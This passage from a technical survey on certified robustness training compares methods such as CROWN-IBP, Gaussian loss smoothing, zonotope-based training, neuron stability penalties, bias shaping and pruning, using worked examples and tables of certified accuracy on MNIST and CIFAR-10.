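With this shift, CROWN-IBP certified 33.06% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. Keeping β at 1 gave 26.66% in Lee and colleagues' comparison. At 2/255, the shift lowered the certified share from 53.78% to 47.74%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit at large radii to the better starting point that tight bounds provide. They also suspect that linear relaxations restrict the network too much at large ε, because in CAP training the weights stopped growing and then shrank slightly as ε rose. Lee and colleagues instead credit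 the smoother IBP loss, which keeps the network from settling into weights that suit only small perturbations. Both explanations could be true, and neither comparison distinguishes between them.

### Penalising the gap in the relaxation

Zhu, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, keep the linear relaxation and train the network to suit it. A relaxation is exact if its worst case is one that the real network can produce. To test this, they take the input x* at which the relaxed bound is worst and run the real network on it. For an upper bound on a logit difference, the penalty is

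d = (relaxed bound) − (real value at x*)

For example, in the two-neuron network with b = 0, the relaxed upper bound is x₁ + 0.4, which reaches its maximum of 0.6 at x₁ = 0.2. The real output there is 0.4, so d = 0.2, which is exactly the over-approximation error. In general, d is at least as large as this error, because the real output at x* may be below the true maximum. Finding x* takes little extra computation, since it is a corner of the input box given by the signs of the bound's coefficients.

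This penalty differs from one on the number of unstable neurons, because a relaxation can be exact even when some neurons are unstable. Reducing d alone doesn't make a network robust, so Zhu and colleagues add the penalty to the verified loss. Also, d can be small even when the relaxation's hidden values differ greatly from the real network's. The researchers found that a second penalty, on these differences, worked better. In all their MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments, both penalties raised certified accuracy compared with the same training without them. The baselines used convex relaxations, so the gains don't show that the penalties overcome IBP's advantage at large radii.

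### Gaussian loss smoothing

If the shape of the loss is the problem, one can change the loss surface and leave the bounds alone. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, replace the loss L at weights θ with its average over random changes to the weights:

L_σ(θ) = E[L(θ + ξ)], where ξ is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ

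They prove that, for any loss that doesn't grow too fast, the smoothed loss is continuous and can be differentiated any number of times. In the example with the jump at w = 0, smoothing with σ = 0.1 replaces the jump with a steep slope. At w = −0.05 the original slope is zero, but the smoothed slope is about −3.2, so training moves back to the right and settles near w = 0.17. On a small network, σ = 10⁻⁶ left a bad local minimum in place, 5·10⁻⁵ removed it, and 5·10⁻⁴ made the loss almost flat.

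The average has no formula for a real network, so Balauca and colleagues estimate its gradient in two ways. One is PGPE (Policy Gradients with Parameter-based Exploration), a zeroth-order method, which uses only values of the loss. It draws random changes ξᵢ, evaluates the loss at θ + ξᵢ and θ − ξᵢ, and sums the ξᵢ, each weighted by the difference between the two losses. Because it compares values, it detects jumps in the loss. It also works with bounds that have no usable gradient, such as α-CROWN's.

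PGPE takes a great deal of compute. With 256 loss evaluations per step, it explores only 128 directions, even though the smallest networks have over a thousand weights. On MNIST, a run at this setting started from a network with 94.02% certified accuracy and reached 94.19% after 304 GPU-hours. Using 1,024 evaluations per step raised this to 94.50% but took 1,192 GPU-hours.

RGS (Randomized Gradient Smoothing) averages ordinary gradients over a few randomly perturbed copies of the weights. With two samples, it doubles the computation needed for training and is up to 40 times faster than PGPE. However, averaged gradients don't account for jumps in the loss. At w = 0 in the example, the smoothed slope is about −3.5, but the slopes on either side of the jump are 0 and 1, so RGS estimates 0.5 and still moves w across the jump.

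The next table gives certified accuracies from a complete verifier, so they don't depend on how well the training bounds can certify a network. CNN3 has 5,000 to 7,000 weights, and CNN5 has 166,000 for MNIST and 281,000 for CIFAR-10. The CROWN columns use DeepPoly, which is equivalent to CROWN.

| Network, data and ε | IBP | CROWN | IBP + PGPE | CROWN + PGPE | CROWN + RGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
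| CNN3, MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% | 91.88% |
| CNN3, MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% | – |
| CNN3, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% | 41.14% |
| CNN3, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% | – |
| CNN5, MNIST, 0.1 | 95.82% | 95.95% | – | – | 97.15% |
| CNN5, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 45.36% | 53.16% | – | – | 54.91% |
| CNN5, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 29.12% | – | – | – | 25.25% |

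IBP beats CROWN in all four CNN3 settings with ordinary gradients but loses to it in all four with PGPE. The PGPE runs may have put IBP at a disadvantage, because they started from networks trained on PGD attacks, whose intervals are very loose. On a still smaller MNIST network, PGPE raised CROWN's certified accuracy from 68.47% to 85.00%, and the even tighter α-CROWN reached 85.15%.

At the larger radii, smoothing doesn't bring CROWN up to the level of ordinary IBP training. Starting from an IBP-trained network helps. On CNN5 at 8/255, it raised the result of CROWN with RGS from 25.25% to 29.25%, slightly above the starting network's 29.12%.

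### Set-based training with zonotopes

Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, train on the size of the whole output set instead of its worst point. They propagate a zonotope and minimise

(1 − ω)·(loss at the centre) + (ω/ε)·(size of the output zonotope)

where ω sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. The size is the square root of the sum of all squared coefficients, divided by the number of outputs. For the zonotope y = 0.2 + 0.2e₁ + 0.1e₃ + 0.1e₄ from the two-neuron network, it is √0.06 ≈ 0.245. The gradient of this term shrinks every coefficient towards zero and so pulls each point of the set towards the centre. Each training step takes more work than an ordinary one by a factor that grows with the number of inputs and neurons.

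Koller and colleagues certified their networks with a single zonotope pass, and the results were mixed. On MNIST at 0.1, set-based training certified 95.89% of images on average, against 95.58% for IBP training. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it certified 37.79%, between IBP's 36.83% and SABR's 39.96%. It did worse than IBP on SVHN (39.60% against 46.93%) and certified almost no images on TinyImageNet (0.02% against 2.89%). The CIFAR-10 baseline is weak, since their IBP network reached only 46.54% clean accuracy, compared with the 70.16% Gowal and colleagues reached at the same radius.

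Their more informative experiment kept the set-based loss and changed only the propagation method. On MNIST, zonotopes certified 96.13% and intervals 95.35%, so tighter bounds helped slightly. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) applies the approach to networks that certify the safety of a dynamical system. These networks have far fewer inputs than image classifiers.

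### A law or an optimisation problem

The paradox that training on tighter bounds gives worse results does not always hold. The theorem rules it out for hBox, tighter relaxations give better results at small radii, and changing the optimiser reversed the order of CROWN and IBP on CNN3. On CNN5 at a radius of 2/255, CROWN beat IBP by 7.8 points even without smoothing.

Optimisation may not explain everything. RGS does not account for discontinuities but did better than PGPE on the CIFAR-10 version of CNN3, so repairing discontinuities can't be the only reason smoothing helps. At large radii, IBP may have an advantage that no optimiser removes. Balauca and colleagues suggest that a large ε makes so many neurons unstable that a network needs strong restrictions before any verifier can handle it, and IBP training imposes them. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes the same bounds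 are used for training and certification. When a complete verifier issues the certificates, the best training loss may be one that makes the verifier's search easier, even if the loss is loose.

The two explanations imply different results for larger networks. If poor optimisation is the main obstacle, tight bounds should gain more from a better optimiser as depth increases, because IBP's excess width compounds from layer to layer. If the restrictions themselves are useful, IBP should keep its lead at large radii however good the optimiser becomes. The evidence favours the first prediction at small radii, but not in every case. One comparison is between CROWN with RGS and MTL-IBP, a strong method that mixes IBP with attacks. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN with RGS led by 1.1 points on CNN5 and by 3.0 on a wider version. On MNIST at 0.1, the same change of network reduced its lead from 0.9 to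 0.4 points.

None of these comparisons includes training on full CROWN bounds for CNN7, the standard CIFAR-10 benchmark network with about 17 million weights, because computing the bounds takes too long. In practice, a larger network trained with bounds that are fast to compute is the better choice for now when network size is not restricted. At radius 2/255, MTL-IBP on CNN7 reaches 63.24% certified accuracy, while CROWN with RGS on the wider CNN5 reaches 59.34%. Tight bounds are worth trying when the network has to be small and the radius is also small.

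## Penalties on the bounds and states of hidden neurons

IBP training and its alternatives with tighter bounds minimise a loss on the network's outputs, so they change a hidden neuron only as far as it affects those outputs. A penalty can act on the hidden neurons directly. Training then minimises the usual loss plus μ times the penalty, where a larger μ makes verification easier but reduces accuracy more. Lin, Ivanov and colleagues describe a general method of finding network properties that help verification tools and rewarding them through an extra "verification loss".

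For a neuron with bounds l and u before activation, a penalty can target either the width u − l or instability, which means that the interval contains zero. The two penalties help different verifiers, and a network can do well on one measure and badly on the other. They are easy to confuse because a narrow interval is less likely to contain zero.

### Penalties on width

Morawiecki and colleagues add the squared widths of the intervals in every layer k to the IBP loss:

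L = κ·L_clean + (1 − κ)·L_ver + Σ_k ‖u_k − l_k‖²

The IBP pass has already computed these bounds, so the penalty adds almost no computation. Its gradient is proportional to the interval width, so it acts most strongly on the widest intervals. The gradient also reaches each layer without passing back through all the later ones. Morawiecki and colleagues expected this to stabilise early training.

Their experiments, which used Gowal and colleagues' architectures and schedule, support this. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, certified accuracy after 100 epochs was more than 20 percentage points higher with the penalty. At ε = 4/255, certified accuracy stayed at zero for over 100 epochs with plain IBP training but improved steadily with the penalty. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, plain IBP training did not converge when the ramp-up was 2.5 times faster than usual, but training with the penalty still worked.

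The final results are less clear. The next table converts the reported errors to accuracies, with IBP providing the certificates.

| Network, data and ε | Clean, IBP | Clean, with penalty | Certified, IBP | Certified, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 81.12% | 50.71% | 0.00% | 38.19% |
| Large, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 59.45% | 47.96% | 34.11% | 36.11% |
| Medium, MNIST, 0.4 | 98.34% | 98.09% | 82.50% | 83.47% |
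| Large, MNIST, 0.4 | 98.34% | 98.38% | 84.99% | 84.42% |
| Medium, SVHN, 8/255 | 63.42% | 78.45% | 44.05% | 45.68% |
| Large, SVHN, 8/255 | 80.00% | 57.38% | 47.63% | 40.84% |

The penalty helps all three medium networks but only one of the large ones. On the large SVHN network, it lowers clean accuracy by more than 22 points and certified accuracy by almost seven. Morawiecki and colleagues suspect that their largest network overfits because the training schedule was too long for a method that learns faster. The penalty may also have been too strong, since its formula has no adjustable weight. The CIFAR-10 figures should also be treated with caution, because the smallest network reached a certified accuracy of 39.88%, well above the 35.28% that *CTBENCH* later measured for a much larger IBP-trained network.

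With the penalty, the hidden intervals were a few orders of magnitude narrower than with plain IBP, but most certified accuracies changed by only a few points. A change of scale could explain part of this. In the two-neuron network, halving the weights and biases of both hidden neurons and doubling the weights from them to y leaves the function unchanged. The hidden intervals become half as wide, but the IBP interval for y and the tightness τ stay the same. Morawiecki and colleagues' sum includes the output layer, which limits how much training can lower the penalty by rescaling but doesn't prevent it from doing so.

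The bound-width penalty in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* covers only hidden neurons, so it is more exposed to this problem. The penalty is the average of u − l over these neurons, and computing it takes one IBP pass per training step. It pushes weights toward zero most strongly when they multiply inputs with wide intervals. In the two-neuron network, it shrinks the weights on x₂, which raises τ. It pushes the weights on x₁ toward zero just as strongly, and only the prediction loss keeps them from shrinking.

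### A proxy that takes one pass

De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, halve the computation of an IBP pass with a penalty named ForwAbs, short for "forward pass in absolute value". It starts from the widths of the input box and multiplies them by the absolute weights of each layer, ignoring the ReLUs:

δ₁ = 2ε|W₁|1, δ_k = |W_k|δ_{k−1}

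The penalty is the sum of the entries of δ in the last layer. De Palma and colleagues add it to the adversarial loss.

This is 2ε times the sum, over all paths from an input to an output, of the product of the absolute weights along the path. It is at least as large as the sum of the IBP widths at the output, and the two are equal when every neuron is active. For a network with no activation functions and a single output, it is proportional to the denominator of τ, so reducing it raises τ if the true range shrinks proportionally less.

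The formula doesn't include biases, so in the two-neuron network the penalty is 1.6 whether b is −0.4, 0 or 1, although the IBP interval for y has a width of 0, 0.8 and 1.6 respectively. The penalty is therefore a loose proxy when many neurons are inactive. However, training cannot reduce it by switching neurons off, whereas it can reduce the verified loss that way.

De Palma and colleagues tested ForwAbs on an 18-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. When they tuned μ to lower the IBP loss, ForwAbs brought it down to about the same level as MTL-IBP, which computes the full bounds. A strong penalty on the sum of the absolute weights did not lower it that far. That penalty treats all weights alike, while ForwAbs accounts for how the weights multiply along a path.

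Even so, a low IBP loss was not enough to obtain certificates in this setting. IBP could certify almost none of the images for the MTL-IBP network, but nearly 20% for a network trained with another mixture of the adversarial and IBP losses. De Palma and colleagues developed ForwAbs mainly to prevent a failure in which networks trained on single-step attacks suddenly lose all resistance to multi-step attacks. ForwAbs prevented this at 8/255 and even at 24/255.

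### Pulling the bounds towards a teacher

A width penalty rewards small values as well as tight bounds. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, avoids this by giving the bounds a target. The target comes from a teacher, a network of the same architecture trained only on attacks, which usually has better clean accuracy. Let aᵢ be the teacher's value for neuron i of the last hidden layer on the unperturbed image, and let lᵢ and uᵢ be the student's IBP bounds for that neuron, here after activation. The penalty is

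Σᵢ max{(lᵢ − aᵢ)², (uᵢ − aᵢ)²}

If the interval has centre c and radius r, each term equals (|c − a| + r)², so the penalty falls when the interval narrows and when its centre moves towards the teacher's value. For an interval of [0, 0.4] and a teacher's value of 0.3, the term is (0.1 + 0.2)² = 0.09. Shrinking the interval to the point 0 leaves the term at 0.09, because the centre moves away from the teacher's value.

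De Palma proves that the sum is at least the largest squared distance between the student's values anywhere in the box and the teacher's values. The main version of the method is less strict because, before computing the penalty, it moves both bounds part of the way towards the student's values on an attacked image, in the same proportion as CC-IBP mixes attacks and bounds in its loss. De Palma reports that this significantly improves the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy, and that students have much higher certified robustness than their teachers.

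### Penalties on instability

The most direct stability penalty comes from *Relaxation-Informed Training* as well. For an unstable neuron it is

min(|l|, u)

and for a stable neuron it is zero. This is the distance by which the nearer bound has to move for the neuron to become stable. A neuron with bounds [−0.1, 1] has a penalty of 0.1, and the gradient raises its lower bound. A neuron with bounds [−1, 0.1] has the same penalty, and the gradient lowers its upper bound. The penalty takes one IBP pass per step, like the bound-width penalty, and averages over all hidden neurons.

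An older penalty, the ReLU stability (RS) loss from *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, uses the product of the two bounds:

−tanh(1 + l·u)

The product of the lower and upper bounds is negative for an unstable neuron and positive for a neuron whose bounds lie strictly on one side of zero. The tanh function keeps the loss between −1 and 1. Unlike min(|l|, u), the RS loss continues to fall after the neuron becomes stable, so it encourages bounds that are further from zero. In the experiments, making the weights sparse was enough to make some previously intractable verification problems tractable. Improving ReLU stability then made verification another 4 to 13 times faster.

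The RS loss is weak when the bounds are wide because tanh becomes flat there. For a neuron with bounds [−0.2, 0.3], the slope of the loss with respect to l is about −0.14. For bounds of [−2, 3] it is only about −0.0005, so the gradient is almost zero for the neuron whose bounds most need tightening. With min(|l|, u), the slope is −1 in both cases.

Another penalty uses the area of the ReLU's relaxation. This is the triangle between the ReLU and its upper line, and its area is u|l|/2. The area's derivative with respect to l is −u/2, so the push grows as the interval widens. The penalty moves both bounds towards zero and pushes the nearer one harder. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* combines a penalty of this type with attacks on a box larger than the one used for testing. The method, IBP-R, trained much faster than earlier methods that work in stages,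 and in 2022 it gave the best results on CIFAR-10 at small radii. Mao and colleagues found in their comparison that its intervals stay loose.

In *Improve Certified Training with Signal-to-Noise Ratio Loss*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) aim to reduce both the variance and the instability of neurons. They argue that certified training often restricts a network so much that it reduces certified robustness. Their losses adapt the signal-to-noise ratio (the strength of a signal relative to the noise around it) to robustness. They report better results than existing methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

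### Why stable neurons don't make intervals tight

The table uses the two-neuron network to show what each penalty can and cannot detect. The first two columns compare b = 0 with b = 1. The third keeps b = 1 but removes the weights on x₂, which leaves the function y = 2x₁ + 2 unchanged. Penalties on individual neurons are averages over the two neurons.

| | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 1, no weights on x₂ |
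|---|---|---|---|
| Width u − l | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| ForwAbs | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| min(\|l\|, u) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| RS loss | −0.69 | −0.95 | −0.96 |
| Area u\|l\|/2 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Error in CROWN's upper bound on y | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Error in IBP's upper bound on y | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Tightness τ of IBP | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Moving b from 0 to 1 cuts min(|l|, u) from 0.4 to 0 for each neuron and makes linear relaxation exact, but it does not improve IBP. The upper bound on y is still 0.4 too high, and τ is still 0.5. Removing the weights on x₂ makes IBP exact, but min(|l|, u) and the area are already zero, so penalizing them would not push training to remove those weights. Of the two changes, only removing the weights affects the width and ForwAbs penalties.

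In a real network the separation is less strict. A stability penalty computed from IBP bounds also has gradients with respect to the weights, and narrower intervals in one layer help stabilise the next. But moving an interval is usually easier than narrowing it. With b slightly above 0, raising the bias of h₁ by 0.1 raises its lower bound by 0.1, while reducing its weight on x₂ by 0.1 raises the bound by only 0.02. Once the lower bound reaches zero, at b = 0.4, min(|l|, u) has no further effect.

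If b starts slightly below 0, the same penalty moves it the other way, to −0.4, where both neurons are inactive. Because min(|l|, u) does not favour active neurons, the numbers of active and inactive neurons need to be monitored separately. Shi and colleagues' warm-up regularisers include a term to balance the two groups.

A network whose neurons are all stable on an image's box is linear on that box, so a strong stability penalty also removes some of the flexibility that the ReLUs provide.

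### The number of neurons to split and the gap in the relaxation

*Relaxation-Informed Training* compares most of these penalties on the same task, though not on image classifiers. It trains small networks to imitate known functions and uses the mixed-integer solver Gurobi to find each network's minimum over the whole input domain, so the input box is much larger, relative to the data, than the box around an image.

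The comparison includes a penalty on the gap between the network's output at a training input x and the lowest or highest output that a linear programming (LP) relaxation allows for the same x. In the two-neuron network with b = 0, both neurons output 0 at x = 0, but the relaxation allows each to reach 0.2, so the gap to the highest output is 0.4. Computing this penalty requires solving a linear program for at least one training input per step.

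The next table gives results for the two-dimensional Ackley function, a standard test function with many local minima. The networks have five hidden layers of 25 neurons, and μ is 0.001. The last two columns give ratios to the results of training without a penalty, averaged over three test functions.

| Penalty | Unstable neurons (of 125) | LP gap | Solving time | Test error | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
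| None | 125.0 | 777.85 | over 1,800 s | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Width | 66.5 | 1.78 | 2.5 s | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| min(\|l\|, u) | 83.3 | 3.54 | 35.7 s | 1.34 | 1.91 |
| RS loss | 122.1 | 759.84 | over 1,800 s | 1.00 | 1.79 |
| LP gap | 125.0 | 0.00 | 74.3 s | 2.17 | 9.74 |
| Width and LP gap | 64.2 | 0.00 | 0.2 s | 3.75 | 7.28 |

The RS loss barely changes the network. Increasing its weight tenfold still left 120.3 neurons unstable, so a low weight doesn't fully explain the result. The gap was 777.85, so the bounds in these networks were extremely wide. The loss would have little effect if its tanh were flat at such wide bounds. This doesn't contradict the earlier speedups, which came from classifiers with small input boxes.

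Surprisingly, the width penalty leaves fewer unstable neurons than the min(|l|, u) penalty, which targets them directly. This may be partly because the network is deep, so narrower intervals in early layers also tighten the bounds in all later ones. The width penalty also reduces accuracy more at this weight, so the comparison is not entirely even.

The solver is faster when there are fewer unstable neurons and when the gap is smaller. The LP gap penalty alone and the combined penalty both reduce the gap almost to zero. The combined penalty also halves the number of unstable neurons, and the solving time falls from 74.3 to 0.2 seconds. At a tenth of the weight, the width penalty alone and the combined penalty leave almost the same number of unstable neurons, 99.3 and 99.8, but the solver takes 470 seconds with the width penalty, where the gap is 8.54, and 2.5 seconds with the combined penalty,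 where the gap is almost zero. At this weight, training with the combined penalty also gave a test error 11% lower than training without a penalty.

### Neuron behaviour consistency

All the stability penalties above need bounds. Liu, Zhao and colleagues, in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2025), work with individual images instead. They call a neuron consistent between an image x and a perturbed image x′ if its value before activation has the same sign on both. Signs give no useful gradient, so they replace this test with a cosine similarity for each layer:

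N(x, x′) = Σ_k cos(v_k, v′_k)/γ_k − KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′))

Here v_k and v′_k are the lists of pre-activation values in hidden layer k. The factor γ_k is smaller for layers with fewer neurons, which gives these layers more weight. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the predicted class probabilities differ.

Each training step starts from a random point in the box and takes several gradient steps to find an x′ that makes N as small as possible. The training loss is L_clean − μN(x, x′). A training step takes about as much computation as one in training on PGD attacks, and the method never computes an interval.

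The cosine only roughly measures whether signs agree. When a layer's values change from (1, 0.1) to (1, −0.1), one neuron changes state but the cosine is still 0.98, whereas a change from (1, 0.1) to (0.1, 1) lowers the cosine to 0.20 without changing any neuron's state. The penalty therefore discourages large changes in a layer's overall pattern more than it discourages neurons near zero from switching. The search for x′ can also miss inputs at which a neuron switches, so a high N doesn't guarantee that any neuron is stable.

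Liu and colleagues trained networks on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and verified them with α,β-CROWN on 1,000 test images, with a limit of 120 seconds per image. The next table covers their largest MNIST network, with about 1.9 million parameters. Each entry gives the share of images verified, followed by the average share of stable neurons. TRADES is another form of adversarial training.

| ε | PGD training | TRADES | RS loss | Consistency |
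|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87.8% / 69.3% | 94.5% / 78.4% | 86.0% / 48.4% | 96.6% / 92.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.2% / 10.0% | 2.3% / 17.2% | 1.5% / 4.3% | 46.3% / 68.7% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.1% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 52.5% |

At 0.2, the verifier could prove robustness for many more images after consistency training than after the other methods, even though most images were probably robust in every network. Accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack was about 96% for all four methods, and clean accuracy was 99.0% with consistency training and 99.1% to 99.3% with the others.

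At 0.3, α,β-CROWN verified no images even though 52.5% of the neurons were stable. PGD attacks failed on 91.9% of the test images, so the verifier was running out of time rather than finding counterexamples. The number of neurons left to split matters more here than the proportion that are stable. α,β-CROWN verified 47.4% of the images for a network with about 0.17 million parameters and a similar share of stable neurons, 53.9%.

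Even on the same architecture, networks with similar shares of stable neurons can differ greatly in how many images the verifier proves robust. Liu and colleagues also trained networks for 200 epochs with another method, then added the consistency penalty for another 200. At 0.3, combining the penalty with the RS loss gave the largest network 53.8% stable neurons, and the verifier proved 38.9% of images robust. Combining it with PGD training gave 57.4% stable neurons, but the verifier proved only 4.4% of images robust. Some unstable neurons may be much harder for the verifier to handle than others, and counting them doesn't measure how far their relaxations are from the ReLU.

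Differences in accuracy can make such comparisons unfair, so Liu and colleagues also compared CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 that had nearly equal clean accuracy. The consistency penalty gave the largest share of verified images in every accuracy range. In the largest network, up to 80.1% of neurons were stable.

These results show that verification is easier with α,β-CROWN. Liu and colleagues report neither τ nor the share of images that IBP can certify, so the results don't show that the IBP bounds are tight.

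### Unstable neurons and lost accuracy

Unstable neurons also seem to affect how well certified training works. De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) compared certified training with adversarial training in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified training had error rates up to 25 percentage points higher than adversarial training on clean images and up to 15 points higher under attack.

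To find out when this gap widens, they varied three factors in experiments with CAP, the relaxation with parallel lines:

- the size of the permitted perturbations
- the number of directions in which an adversary can perturb the input
- the distance between the classes, using artificial data in which each class lies on a sphere of a different radius

Larger perturbations, more directions and a smaller distance between the classes all widened the gap. With more directions, the gap on the artificial data reached 25 points for clean errors and 45 points for errors under attack. The same changes increased the share of unstable neurons, summed over all training epochs.

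De Bartolomeis and colleagues stress that this is a correlation, because nobody can change the number of unstable neurons while keeping everything else fixed. They suggest that unstable neurons loosen the relaxation, which then covers inputs on the wrong side of the class boundary and restricts training too much. But their account also points to a possible common cause, which is that the classes are close together. The network then needs more linear pieces to separate them, and neurons change state where these pieces meet. Some unstable neurons may therefore be necessary for accuracy, and a penalty that removes them would then reduce it.

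### Recognising a penalty that is too strong

The most reliable sign that the penalty's weight is too high is that accuracy under attack falls while the penalty improves. On Liu and colleagues' second-smallest MNIST network, adding the consistency penalty to PGD training raised the share of stable neurons at ε = 0.2 from 66.1% to 92.3%. However, clean accuracy fell from 98.3% to 92.6%, accuracy under attack from 88.8% to 76.0%, and the share of verified images from 71.3% to 59.5%. The network became easier to analyse, but there were fewer robust images to verify. On the largest network, the same combination raised the verified share by 83.2 points and reduced clean accuracy by only 0.4 points, so the right weight depends on the size of the network.

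For the five-layer networks in *Relaxation-Informed Training*, raising the weight μ of the width penalty from 0.001 to 0.01 reduced the number of unstable neurons from 66.5 to 21.7 and the solving time from 2.5 to 0.02 seconds. But the average test error rose from 1.75 to 11.04 times the error without a penalty, and the faster solving hardly justifies such a loss of accuracy. In one larger network, the combined penalty at the higher weight even raised the average solving time from 0.06 to 90 seconds.

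If accuracy under attack stays high but the verifier keeps timing out, the penalty is too weak or targets the wrong property. If both accuracies fall, μ should be lower. A rising share of inactive neurons can also be a sign that μ is too high.

### Matching the penalty to the verifier

A stability penalty alone is a poor choice when IBP provides the certificates. The verified loss already reduces the paths that would cancel, and a width penalty can help in the early epochs. ForwAbs is an option when even a full IBP pass is too slow, but the evidence for it so far covers only the IBP loss and resistance to attacks. Rescaling can reduce widths without improving tightness, so a penalty's success should be judged by τ or the IBP-certified accuracy.

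The area penalty suits a single pass of CROWN or another linear relaxation better, because it measures the error that each unstable neuron introduces.

A complete verifier has to split neurons as well as bound them. The results with Gurobi support combining a penalty that stabilises neurons with one that tightens the relaxation, although the networks tested were small and had few inputs. For image classifiers, evidence directly supports IBP-R and the consistency penalty, on CIFAR-10 at small radii and on MNIST up to a radius of about 0.2. The consistency penalty is easier to add to an existing adversarial training program because it needs no bounds during training.

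## Removing, linearising or reshaping neurons

Stability penalties only encourage neurons to stay on one side of zero. A more direct approach is to change the neurons themselves by shifting their biases, removing them or replacing their activation functions. Most of these edits either make a neuron linear or hold it constant. Both kinds of edit help a linear relaxation, but they affect IBP very differently.

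### Linear and constant neurons

In the two-neuron network with b = 0, both ReLUs have inputs in [−0.4, 0.4]. The table shows how replacing ReLU(z) with the line 0.5z + 0.1 or the constant 0.1 affects y.

| Edit | Exact range of y | IBP range | CROWN's upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | [0, 0.4] | [0, 0.8] | 0.6 |
| Both neurons linear | [0, 0.4] | [−0.2, 0.6] | 0.4 |
| h₂ constant | [0.1, 0.5] | [0.1, 0.5] | 0.5 |
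| Both neurons constant | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A linear neuron needs no relaxation, so CROWN's bound becomes exact. The IBP range is still twice as wide as the exact range, because both neurons depend on x₂ and their intervals don't capture this shared dependence. A flatter line shrinks both ranges by the same factor, so τ stays at 0.5.

A constant neuron has an interval of zero width, so it passes on neither kind of error. If h₂ is constant, x₂ reaches y along only one path, so nothing can cancel and IBP is exact. But the network loses any information h₂ carried.

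Linear neurons can tighten IBP's bounds if their weights are first multiplied into the next layer, as in merging the last layer. In the example this gives y = x₁ + 0.2, for which IBP is exact. If only some of a layer's neurons are linear, the merged terms become direct connections from the previous layer to the next one.

### Bias shaping

The smallest edit changes only a neuron's bias. Xu, Mozumder and colleagues introduced bias shaping in *Training for Verification* (2024). They apply it during training, once every 5 to 50 batches:

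1. Estimate each neuron's bounds l and u before activation, using IBP, a tighter method or sampled inputs.
2. Rank the unstable neurons by min(|l|, u), the distance to stability.
3. Select the nearest 2% or 5%, leaving out any neuron whose distance exceeds a threshold.
4. Raise the bias by |l| if the lower bound is nearer to zero, or reduce it by u if the upper bound is nearer.

With b = 0.1 in the two-neuron network, both neurons have bounds [−0.3, 0.5]. Raising the biases by 0.3 makes the bounds [0, 0.8], so both neurons are always active. IBP's upper bound on y is 0.4 too high before and after the shift. The shift also raises y from 0.2 to 0.8 at x₁ = x₂ = 0, which further training has to correct. Each bias is the same for every image, so a shift that stabilises a neuron on one image can destabilise it on another.

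Xu and colleagues tested each network on 50 problems (ten images at five radii), with a limit of 300 seconds per problem. On an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, the RS loss raised the share of stable neurons by more than 26 percentage points without reducing accuracy. Bias shaping raised that share by another 7 points but reduced accuracy by just over one point. With a one-point drop in accuracy, bias shaping let α,β-CROWN solve 1.67 times as many problems as on the ordinary network. A solved problem can be either a proof or a counterexample, so this increase is not a gain in certified accuracy.

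On a convolutional CIFAR-10 network, the radii were below 1/255 and most neurons were already stable. No method could raise the share of stable neurons by more than about one percentage point without losing accuracy.

### Pruning

Pruning sets individual weights, or all the weights of a neuron, to zero. Xu and colleagues also propose stable pruning, which removes the unstable neurons whose upper bounds are closest to zero. A neuron with an upper bound of 0.1 never outputs more than 0.1 on the box, so removing it changes little, and further training can compensate for the change. Stable pruning was the best of their methods on the CIFAR-10 network.

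Removing neurons helps verifiers more than removing single weights, according to *Verification of Neural Networks* (2020). The study used fully connected networks with about 50,000 connections, and complete verifiers could not handle most of these networks within ten minutes. Neuron pruning helped every tool, while weight pruning helped only when the networks were small and a large share of the weights, such as 90%, was removed.

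Li, Chen and colleagues ran a larger comparison in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness Of Neural Networks?* Their basic method trains a network, removes the 20% of convolutional weights with the smallest magnitude, resets the rest to their initial values and trains again. After 16 rounds, about 3% of these weights remain. A variant adds the NRS loss, a version of the RS loss adapted to batch normalisation. Network slimming instead removes the channels with the smallest scale factors in batch normalisation.

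The tests used a seven-layer network with 6.7 million parameters and 200 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 2/255. The verifier was β-CROWN, with a limit of 300 seconds per image. The certified training used CROWN-IBP.

| Training | Pruning | Remaining | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | None | 100% | 82.4% | 1.5% |
| Adversarial | Smallest weights, NRS loss | 3% of weights | 60.7% | 25.0% |
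| Adversarial | Network slimming | 35% of channels | 56.9% | 26.0% |
| Certified | None | 100% | 54.1% | 43.0% |
| Certified | Smallest weights | 13% of weights | 61.0% | 50.1% |
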